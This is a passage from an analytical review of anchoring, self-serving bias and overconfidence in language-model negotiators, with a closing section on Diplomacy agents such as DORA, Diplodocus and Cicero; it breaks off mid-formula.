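A seller who paid more for an item will ask for more and hold out for more. The opening and final prices will then rise together even if the buyer ignores the opening. To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep each side's true value the same across the negotiations being compared.

The supply contracts Liang and Xu studied, in which only the buyer knew the demand, show how much difference this makes. The table gives the correlation between opening and final terms for all negotiations together, then for each level of demand.

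| Who opened | Term | All negotiations | High demand only | Low demand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Buyer | Payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Seller | Payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

When buyers made the first offer, most of the apparent link between the quantity they proposed and the final order came from demand, which affected both. When sellers made the first offer, pooling the negotiations instead hid part of the link, because similar first offers led to large orders in some negotiations and small ones in others.

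Even the figures for a single level of demand mix nine models and four patience settings. A model that opens low and concedes little will also finish low, regardless of how its opening affects the other side. Going first hardly helped. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

It is safer for the experimenter to set the first number and keep everything else the same. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes close to this by opening the same simulated camera market at $550 or $520 with GPT and Gemini models, and it reports an anchoring effect. Prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes took back concessions, which people rarely do.

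Even when the opening offer is preset, splitting the difference remains a rival explanation to anchoring. Suppose a buyer always counters with $60 and the two sides meet halfway. The price is $80 if the seller opens at $100 and $90 if the seller opens at $120, even though the buyer's view of what the item is worth hasn't changed. The buyer's first counteroffer is better evidence of anchoring, because a buyer with the human bias would counter $120 with more than $60.

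### NegotiationArena and its rerun

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated anchoring between model negotiators. Its platform, NegotiationArena, has models split a sum of money, exchange resources or haggle over the price of an object. In the anchoring test, GPT-4 haggled with a copy of itself 100 times, and the seller always made the first offer. The seller's cost was a random number from 20 to 40, and the buyer's value was one from 60 to 80. The correlation between opening and final prices was 0.716.

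Costs varied from game to game, so some of that correlation may arise because sellers with higher costs asked for more and got more. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference, with each new offer closely tracking the average of the previous two, which is enough to link the first price to the last.

In another of their tests, the buyer was told to value the item at about ten times the seller's cost. A sensible buyer would accept the asking price or offer less, but GPT-4 offered more than the asking price in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. The large number in the buyer's instructions seems to have influenced its offers more than the seller's price did. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 treats meeting in the middle as part of negotiating, even when the middle is worse for it than the seller's offer.

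In other games, the seller's cost was always 40, the buyer's value was always 60, and the seller always made the first offer. Most pairs of models still settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 buyers paid only about 41 on average. So these sellers did not get the advantage that people usually get from going first.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the three games with six newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report the anchoring test for two of them, again over 100 games of self-play each. This time they put every price on a scale from the seller's cost (0) to the buyer's value (1):

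scaled price = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's value − seller's cost)

On this scale, the opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation persisted when the researchers varied the randomness of the models' word choices. From the lowest setting to the highest, it rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude and from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini.

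The scale, which appears to correct for differences in true values, can create a correlation between opening and closing prices where there is none. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the scaled prices are 0.75 and 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The scaled opening and closing prices are perfectly correlated, although the actual prices are the same in both cases.

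Something like this probably happened to some extent, because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with quite different costs opened at the same round numbers, especially 50, which they call semantic anchoring. The correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 may therefore overstate the effect of the first offer, and comparing them with GPT-4's 0.716 doesn't show that newer models are more prone to anchoring.

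A further test widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value from 10 to 90. Sellers earned more when the gap was small and buyers earned more when it was large, with the switch at about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. This is probably because the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, so it opens too low when that value is high. People also risk making a first offer that pulls the price against their own interests, which Petrowsky and colleagues call mis-anchoring.

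### Telling the seller to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tried to cause anchoring instead of looking for it in correlations. They took 161 items from the CraigslistBargain price negotiations, along with each side's target price. Models haggled over every item twice in each of three conditions, which makes 322 negotiations per condition:

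1. Neither side had any instruction about anchoring.
2. The seller's prompt told it to start above its target price.
3. The seller had the same instruction, and the buyer's prompt warned of the tactic.

GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each bargained with a copy of itself. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also acted as buyers. OpenAI's o1 faced a GPT-4o seller, and QwQ faced a Qwen2.5 seller.

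A buyer scored 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying a notional upper limit, which the researchers set three tenths of the way down from the seller's target to the buyer's. The agents never saw this limit, and many paid more than it, which gave them a negative score. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, so the limit was $2,244. Without instructions, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150, a score of 0.13 for the buyer. With the instruction to start high, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450, a score of −0.29. The high opening thus went with a loss of 0.42. The average losses were:

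| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's score without instructions | Loss when the seller opened high | Loss when the buyer had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Every buyer model paid more when the seller's first offer was high. Warning the models about anchoring reduced the effect but eliminated it only for QwQ. Takenami and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew about anchoring were still affected by it.

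Their conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring is too broad. QwQ did lose clearly less than Qwen2.5, the model it was developed from. Without a warning, however, o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o. It still paid less, but only because it was a better buyer to begin with. When both had a warning, o1 was clearly less affected by the anchor.

The researchers also gave each agent a random personality, using adjectives for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). No trait correlated significantly with the buyer's loss, and the largest correlation was 0.10. Agreeable buyers were not significantly easier to anchor than disagreeable ones. This doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause of anchoring, because a few adjectives in a prompt may change a model's tone more than its decisions.

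After each negotiation, the agents filled in a satisfaction questionnaire written for people. In 32 of the 50 conversations the researchers examined, the GPT-4o buyer gave higher ratings after the high opening, although it had paid more. The researchers suggest that the buyer counted bargaining the seller down as a success. In the human studies, ambitious offers left the other side less satisfied and more likely to walk away, and in two experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, anger accounted for both effects. An outrageous offer may therefore be less risky for a seller when the buyer is a model than when the buyer is a person.

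The instruction could change more than the seller's opening offer, which is the design's weak point. In the apartment example, the opening offer rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300. If the buyer's offer had stayed the same and the two had split the difference, the final price would have risen by only $100. The seller also came down by $300 instead of $400, so part of the buyer's loss may come from tougher bargaining after the opening offer.

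### The buyers at $225,000

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on the same task, the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's private value was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so any price in between suited both. Four small models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each played 100 negotiations against themselves. The human results came from an earlier experiment.

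| Negotiators | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Median final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | $229,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $228,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $225,000 | $227,500 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $227,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | $226,500 | $226,300 |

Shah and colleagues report that the model buyers opened at the seller's floor of $225,000, while people opened near the midpoint of $230,000. The model buyers' opening offers were almost the same when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

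These figures may not be opening offers. The paper defines an anchor in one place as the first offer and in another as the centre of a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers. The human figures make more sense as centres. If they were first offers, the typical buyer would have begun by offering $1,000 more than the typical seller was asking, leaving them no gap to negotiate.

The seller's floor was also supposed to be secret, yet the buyers from all four models opened at exactly that price. They may only have been repeating their instructions. Shah and colleagues ran further scenarios in which one side had more bargaining power, and the buyer prompts they print for these give the same figure, $225,000, as the target price.

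This behaviour differs from the human bias, although both are called anchoring. A person with the bias hears the other side's number and ends up closer to it than they otherwise would. The buyers who paid more after a high opening in Takenami and colleagues' experiment come closest to showing this bias. A negotiator who opens with an extreme offer is using anchoring as a tactic and may not be susceptible to the bias. In the supply contracts, for example, Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers, and as a buyer it ended up with two thirds against the flagship models of OpenAI and Alibaba. A model can also repeat a number from its prompt without using a tactic or being influenced by the other side.

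### Whether better models bargain better

Shah and colleagues also claim that the ability to negotiate does not improve with better models. Their experiment can't establish this because it left out large models and had each model bargain against a copy of itself. Every price between $225,000 and $235,000 creates the same total surplus of $10,000, so the price only determines how the two copies split it. A deal at $225,000 means the model bargained very well as the buyer and very badly as the seller, so the price doesn't measure its overall ability to negotiate.

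Researchers have to pair a better model with a weaker one to find out whether it bargains better. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer. In Ríos and colleagues' games, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. When it proposed how to split a sum with GPT-4.1 mini, it kept 83% on average. Liang and Xu also cite Anthropic's Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones.

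Capability alone does not determine how well models bargain when they come from different companies. In the supply contracts, the flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus as a seller against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Better models do sometimes bargain better, but a high score on other tests doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether models are easier to anchor than people

First offers correlate more strongly with final prices for models in NegotiationArena's price game (0.72 to 0.91) than for people in comparable talks (0.67), but this does not mean that first offers move models further. Two copies of one model resemble each other much more than two strangers do, and with less random variation, the same effect produces a higher correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every extra dollar in the first offer added exactly ten cents to the final price, the correlation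 would be 1 even though the first offer had little effect on the price.

Shah and colleagues gave people and models the same task, but they compared the offers each side made and did not vary the other side's number. So none of these experiments shows a larger anchoring effect in models than in people on the same task.

Petrowsky and colleagues tested anchoring in 1,052 people, who acted as the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant with a limit of $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and rejected anything below its first offer until the buyer had made four counteroffers. The seller's script does not get tougher when the opening is higher, and the buyer's counteroffers directly measure the first offer's influence. A model could take the buyer's place without any change to the procedure, and its results could then be compared with the human ones.

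In a second version of the experiment, 1,069 people negotiated to buy a café, with several issues open so that the two sides could trade one against another. Testing models on both versions would show how far a high first price moves them, and whether the effect weakens, as it does in people, when the negotiation covers more than price.

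## Whether taking a side changes what a model thinks fair or likely

Giving a language model a side can change what it calls fair or likely, but not always in that side's favour. When models divided goods among three people, being one of the three sometimes raised their own share and sometimes lowered it. Models that debated each other nearly always expected to win. But models that played an opinion's author gave up the opinion more easily than they expected the real author to. The evidence for a human-style self-serving bias is therefore strongest for confidence and weak for fairness. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

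### Other biases with similar names

Psychologists use "self-serving bias" for both the error in bargaining and the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. A negotiator can do the second after the talks without having misjudged anything during them. Broad surveys of bias in models don't settle whether models have the bargaining version. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of every one in at least some models, but they based their tests on managers' decisions rather than disputes between two sides.

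Models can also favour themselves over other models. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched names to words in its own favour 98% of the time against Gemini. Through the programming interface, without being told which model it was, it did so 53% of the time, close to chance. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. Falsely identifying it as Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2%, so nearly all the pleasant words went to Gemini.

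This preference is for a name. An agent representing a plaintiff doesn't share a name with its client, so a preference for "GPT" gives it no reason to rate the client's claim as strong. But the experiment does show that a small change can alter what a model favours. Lehr and colleagues also review studies in which models rated their own writing above that of other models. Those results are harder to interpret, because the models' own writing may have been better, or just more familiar to them.

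### Dividing goods as an outsider and as a recipient

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models for the fairest way to divide a set of objects among several people who valued them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The model usually divided the objects among other people, but two of the problems also had versions in which it was one of the three recipients.

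The table shows how many points a recipient got in each model's most common division, first when the model was an outsider and then when it was that recipient.

| Problem and recipient | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, second person | 93 → 48 | 93 → 93 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 |
| First problem, third person | 20 → 25 | 20 → 20 | 43 → 23 | 43 → 52 |
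| Second problem, second person | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 60 → 40 | 60 → 20 |
| Second problem, third person | 52 → 97 | 97 → 97 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 54 |

The model's own share rose by more than two points in three of the sixteen cases and fell by at least twenty points in four. It hardly changed in the other nine. A consistent self-serving bias would have raised the share much more often.

The largest rise and one of the largest falls come from the same division, which gives the three people 48, 20 and 97 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured it as the third person and gained from it, while GPT-4o favoured it as the second person and lost. This division totals 165 points, slightly more than the 160 in the one GPT-4o preferred as an outsider. Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models tend to maximise the total when the prompt doesn't ask for fairness. Becoming a recipient may therefore have made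 these two models give less weight to fairness, without changing the weight they gave to their own points.

These measurements are also noisy. GPT-4o's most common answer as a recipient made up only 20% to 38% of its answers. For every model except GPT-4o, changing the order of the objects or people in the prompt changed the most common division in several cases, so some of the changes in the table may have little to do with the role.

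People who answered the same problems in a questionnaire showed no significant difference between the two positions, so this task showed no human bias for a model to inherit. This may be because a table of numbers leaves little to interpret, unlike the conflicting evidence in the accident case. A fair test of models should use material as ambiguous as the accident case.

When a model writes its own division, the result depends on its skill at finding divisions as well as on what it thinks is fair. In the second problem, 32.6% of people chose the division that made everyone equally well off by their own valuation. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts. But when given a menu of five divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o chose that one more than 80% of the time. Asking models to choose from a menu, once as an outsider and once as a recipient, would measure their sense of fairness more directly.

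### Offers and demands in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Meta-analyses of human experiments find that proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average.

The game can reveal a double standard. A player with a self-serving sense of fairness might think 30% is enough for somebody else but insist on 50% when receiving an offer. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both positions, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person. The last column shows the change in the offer, in percentage points, when the model advised a person instead of playing for itself. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

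| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept | Change in offer when advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −12.8* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | −10.2* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −5.3* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −71.6* |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | +0.9 |

All six models offered more than they demanded, which is the opposite of the double standard but only weak evidence about fairness. A player can accept 10% while thinking it unfair, because the alternative is nothing, and can offer 50% just to avoid a refusal. The models' explanations mostly treated fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and give away $9 to make acceptance likely.

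In the last column, four of the six models gave away significantly less when advising a person than when playing for themselves. As responders, five of the six also set a lower minimum when advising a person, while Llama 3.2 3B raised its minimum by about 30 points. In a single game, accepting a low offer earns more than refusing it, so most of the models gave a person more profitable advice than they followed themselves.

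The large change for Llama 3.3 70B may be partly due to a misunderstanding. With $10 at stake, it gave about 92% to another AI when playing for itself, but about 20% when advising a person. The prompt described the $10 as money "to distribute between yourself" and the other player, while the answer form used "distribute" for the part to give away. A model could easily have entered the whole sum there by mistake.

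Even without that problem, following a client's interests is different from believing they are fair. None of these prompts asked the models what a neutral person would consider a fair split, as Thompson and Loewenstein asked their union and management negotiators. Apart from GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the models are also small, and none is close to the best models of late 2026.

### Summarising a case for one side

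People with a self-serving bias remember or weigh evidence selectively. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) looked for similar selectivity in language models' summaries of 200 decisions by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised each decision four times. For criminal cases, the prompts described a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or no role. For private cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

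Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as helping or hurting one side, and checked which items appeared in each summary. For criminal cases, the measure of slant was:

slant = share of helpful items included − share of harmful items included

Here "helpful" means helpful to the defence. If a summary includes 60% of the facts that help the defence and 50% of those that hurt it, its slant is +0.10. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the labelling, and the table gives both results.

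| Role in the prompt | Slant in facts (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) | Slant in reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047, 0.048 | −0.044, −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026, 0.030 | −0.071, −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001, 0.019 | −0.093, −0.105 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012, 0.041 | −0.025, −0.036 |

The summaries show little sign of cherry-picked facts. The facts in the defence lawyer's summaries favoured the defence by only one or two percentage points more than those in the prosecutor's, and the facts in summaries written without an assigned role favoured it even more. The reasoning differed more clearly, by about seven points. In private cases, the two labelling models disagreed about which lawyer's summaries included more reasoning helpful to the plaintiff.

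Human readers saw a much larger difference than the item counts would suggest. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers to be favourable to the defence, compared with less than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. There were only five criminal cases, so the exact percentages mean little. The slant probably lies more in how o1 orders and argues the material than in what it includes.

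The prompts asked for this. They told models acting as defence lawyers to summarise the arguments that supported the client, then the facts behind those arguments, and then to rebut likely counterarguments. A model that does this is following instructions and may still have an accurate view of the case. The negotiators in the teachers' pay experiment recalled the facts selectively without any such instructions.

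Cho and colleagues conclude that models select material to suit their role even when the prompt tells them to be balanced, but their design doesn't really test this, because no role appeared both with and without that instruction. The prompts told judges to be impartial and prosecutors to consider evidence on both sides, but told the private parties' lawyers and the defence to argue for a client. The judge's and prosecutor's summaries were fairly similar, so being told to be balanced may even have helped.

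### Debaters who both expect to win

Models look most like biased litigants when they predict whether they will win. In one experiment, ten models held 60 policy debates, each between two different models. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, all much weaker than today's best models. After the opening, rebuttal and closing rounds, each side privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so two accurate forecasts would add up to 100.

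The experimenters also had each model debate a copy of itself. In one version, they told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The last two columns show how often both sides were confident at the end of the same debate.

| Opponent | Average confidence after the opening | Average confidence after the closing | Both sides above 50% | Both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
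| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 95% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |

In all 60 debates between different models, both sides finished believing they would probably win. Suppose two litigants felt the same way about a lawsuit that would award the plaintiff either $100,000 or nothing. At 83% confidence each, the plaintiff expects to win $83,000 and the defendant expects to lose $17,000. Their estimates are $66,000 apart, so they will go to trial unless it would cost them at least that much in total. At 57% confidence each, the gap is only $14,000.

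Stating the odds worked very well for some models. Of two reasoning models, o3-mini started and finished at exactly 50%, and QwQ-32B stayed within half a point of 50%. But Qwen-Max rose from 43% to 62% during the debate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 36% to 54%.

American college debaters are also overconfident. They put their chances of winning at about 65% on average, which is close to the models' starting confidence against copies of themselves, although the debaters' estimates vary far more than the models' do.

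It is less certain that having a side caused the overconfidence. A debater may expect to win because it thinks its case is strong or because it thinks it argues well. Debates against a copy make the second explanation less likely, since neither copy is the better debater. But a model might also answer around 70% to almost any question about its chances. One test would be to ask each model how likely its *opponent* was to win. Another high number would suggest a habit of giving high numbers rather than belief in its own side. The experimenters could also ask the same model to predict the winner as a member of the audience.

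### When models give up an assigned view

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that models were easier to persuade when the view under attack was their own, which suggests that taking a side does not always make a model more confident in it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the person who posted the opinion and the other had not.

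Eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, judged every reply in two roles. In one, the model played the author and said whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it was an observer and predicted whether the author's view would change.

All eight models accepted more replies as the author than as an observer. The paper's error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies as the author but about 20% as an observer. The real authors had accepted exactly half. People usually err in the opposite direction, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

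Models were more accommodating when playing the author than when judging as observers, but not always more accommodating than people. GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the replies even as the author. No model was good at predicting which replies had worked. GPT-5.5, the best of them, agreed with the real authors only slightly more often than chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models concede because the first-person prompt addresses the argument directly to them, which brings out the agreeableness that preference tuning tends to create. The setting may also matter, because people who post on ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, so a model playing one of them has good reason to be open to them.

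This doesn't contradict the debate results, because the tasks differ. The debaters had a contest to win and had already written speeches for their side before they first rated their chances, while the models playing forum authors had written nothing themselves and had no reason to resist. An agent that negotiates for a user has a goal and writes arguments for it, as a debater does, but it also receives the other side's arguments as messages addressed to it. It could therefore be too confident in its forecasts and still concede too readily during the talks. If so, a test of confidence alone would poorly predict how it bargains.

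### Whether a bias needs a stake

People can make self-serving judgments even when they have nothing to gain, so the term may also fit a language model, which doesn't keep any of the settlement. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one acted as a justice, with the roles assigned at random. Afterwards the students predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

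Of the students who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices. In most semesters, students learned their role in class, read for up to 30 minutes and argued for 10, so 40 minutes or less was enough to produce the bias. The gap was about the same in one semester when students learned their role five days ahead.

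Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the students had finished playing their roles when they answered and no longer had any reason to favour one side. A better explanation may be that people who build a case come to see ambiguous evidence as fitting it. Something similar could happen in a language model even without any wish to win, because each word it writes depends on the text before it, including its own arguments. A model that has just written three speeches for one side has a lot of one-sided text to draw on when it makes a forecast. That would fit the rise in the debaters' confidence from round to round, although nobody has isolated this cause.

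Another advantage of using the student study's design to test models is that nobody has to know the right answer. The two groups read the same material, so they cannot both be right if their average predictions differ. The difference doesn't show which side is biased or how many people are. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

The students made their predictions outside their roles, while the debating models made theirs in the middle of a contest, so a model may have been acting the part of a confident debater. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The models wrote private notes before each rating, and the rating usually matched the confidence in the notes. In the name experiments, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to be neutral and unbiased did not reduce its preference for the name it had been given. But a model can stay in character in its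 private notes, and a preference for a name is much simpler than a forecast. A more convincing test would end the debate, tell the model that its role is over and then ask for a prediction.

### Correcting the bias in people and models

Telling people to be neutral seems to do little to reduce the bias. In his survey, Spamann reminded some students that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Babcock and colleagues had earlier told participants in the injury case about the self-serving bias, but telling them had no effect on their predictions or on how often they settled. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

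Having participants list the weaknesses of their own case did work, closing most of the gap between the two sides' predictions. The instructions explained that disputants are often surprised by a judge's ruling because they haven't thought carefully about these weaknesses. The exercise also shortened the talks from an average of 4.1 rounds to 2.4 and cut average legal costs from $27,308 to $13,478. Spamann also cites an experiment by Schweizer that eliminated the bias by having people estimate the separate probabilities in a case and then showing them the combined result. Both methods give people a specific task that makes them use evidence they might otherwise ignore.

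The debate experimenters tried the closest equivalent for models, a prompt instructing each one to think through why it would win but also to consider explicitly why its opponent could. When models debated copies of themselves with this prompt, their average confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, compared with 11 points without it. But they were overconfident from the start, with initial confidence slightly higher than without the prompt, and the two sides' final forecasts still added up to about 140%.

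This result is much weaker than the one in people, but the exercises differed. The human participants had to list only the weaknesses of their case, while the models' prompt also asked for reasons they would win. Listing strengths first may restore a model's confidence. Asking models only for weaknesses, before they have argued anything, would make the comparison fairer.

Stating the 50% chance reduced confidence more than any other prompt, but it did so by giving the model the answer. In a real dispute nobody knows the odds, and a made-up figure could do as much harm as the bias. A user who wants a realistic forecast would do better to ask for one in a separate conversation, giving the model the file without saying which side the user is on. The model then has no assigned side, but it also lacks anything the agent has learned in the talks.

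None of the model experiments described here uses the mock injury case, though it would suit them well. An experimenter could put the role before the case file in one version of the prompt and after it in another, as Babcock and colleagues did with people. Most language models process text in order, so a role given after the file can affect only how the model uses the evidence in its answer, not how it first processes it. The experimenter would have to change the names, facts and amounts, because papers about the case have been public since the 1990s and a model trained on them may have memorized the judge's award.

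## Diplomacy-playing systems

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, with no obligation to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game at a strong human level, and general-purpose language models now play it without special training. The game is an awkward test of the fixed-pie bias because the seven players do compete for a fixed total. Two players can still gain together at the others' expense, so a player who treats every ally's gain as their own loss will miss good moves. Cicero found many such moves, but its wins came more from planning than from persuasion.

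### Seven powers and 34 centres

The board is a map of Europe before the First World War. The players control Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 territories, 34 of which contain supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unclaimed. A power can keep one army or fleet for every centre it controls, and the first to hold 18 wins.

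At the start of each turn, players can exchange private messages. Everyone then secretly writes orders for their units, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring territory or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of 1, each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins. A lone army can't push out another lone army, so players often need a neighbour's support to take a defended centre. The neighbour can promise that support and then order something else.

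If nobody reaches 18 centres, the surviving players can agree to a draw. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, describe the game as zero-sum and score a draw by squaring the number of centres, C, that each player holds:

score of player *i* = C*ᵢ*² ÷ (sum of all seven players' C²)

The scores always add up to 100%. Suppose Austria and Italy hold five centres each, Turkey holds six, and the other four powers hold six, four, four and four. Austria and Italy each score 25 ÷ 170, or 14.7%. If each takes two centres from Turkey, both rise to 49 ÷ 186, or 26.3%, while Turkey falls from 21.2% to 2.2%.

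The fixed-pie belief is true of the seven players as a group but not of Austria and Italy, whose combined score rose from 29% to 53%. The belief becomes more accurate for these two as the game goes on, because only one of them can reach the 18 supply centers needed to win. Austria may also have a good reason, unrelated to the bias, to refuse the alliance, since Italy could accept its help and then attack it.

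### Why practice against copies was not enough

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, entirely through self-play and with no human games. In a two-player variant, DORA became better than any human. With seven players, an agent's performance depended on the other players. A single agent trained on human games did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly among six agents trained on human games.

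In a two-player zero-sum game, a good enough strategy works against anyone. But alliances in Diplomacy also require players to understand each other's signals. Because many sets of signals are possible, copies of one agent can settle on a set that no person uses. The same problem appeared earlier in Deal or No Deal, where agents drifted away from English.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that an agent trained by self-play moved away from human conventions even when it started from an imitation of human players. They therefore penalised the agent throughout training for straying from human-like play. They entered two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, without messages. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions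 had the highest average scores.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero added conversation to this approach. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They began with 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million in all. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, to predict players' messages. Other models learned to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation.

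During a game, Cicero worked through these steps whenever it sent or received a message:

1. It predicted every other player's orders, starting from what people tend to do in that position after that conversation and adjusting towards the orders that would serve the player best.
2. It chose the orders for itself that did best against those predictions.
3. It chose orders to suggest to the player it was talking to. It considered only orders that the player was likely to give, and picked the ones that helped Cicero most.
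4. The language model wrote messages that fitted both sets of orders.
5. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a victim of an attack.

For the fourth step, the language model had to learn how messages relate to plans, but the human messages came with no record of what the sender intended. So the developers had another model label each message with the moves it implied, and they trained that labeling model only on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders. As a result, Cicero's messages were mostly honest, although people often lie in Diplomacy.

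The predictions in the first step assume that each player *i* wants to maximise:

U*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) = u*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ · D_KL(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*)

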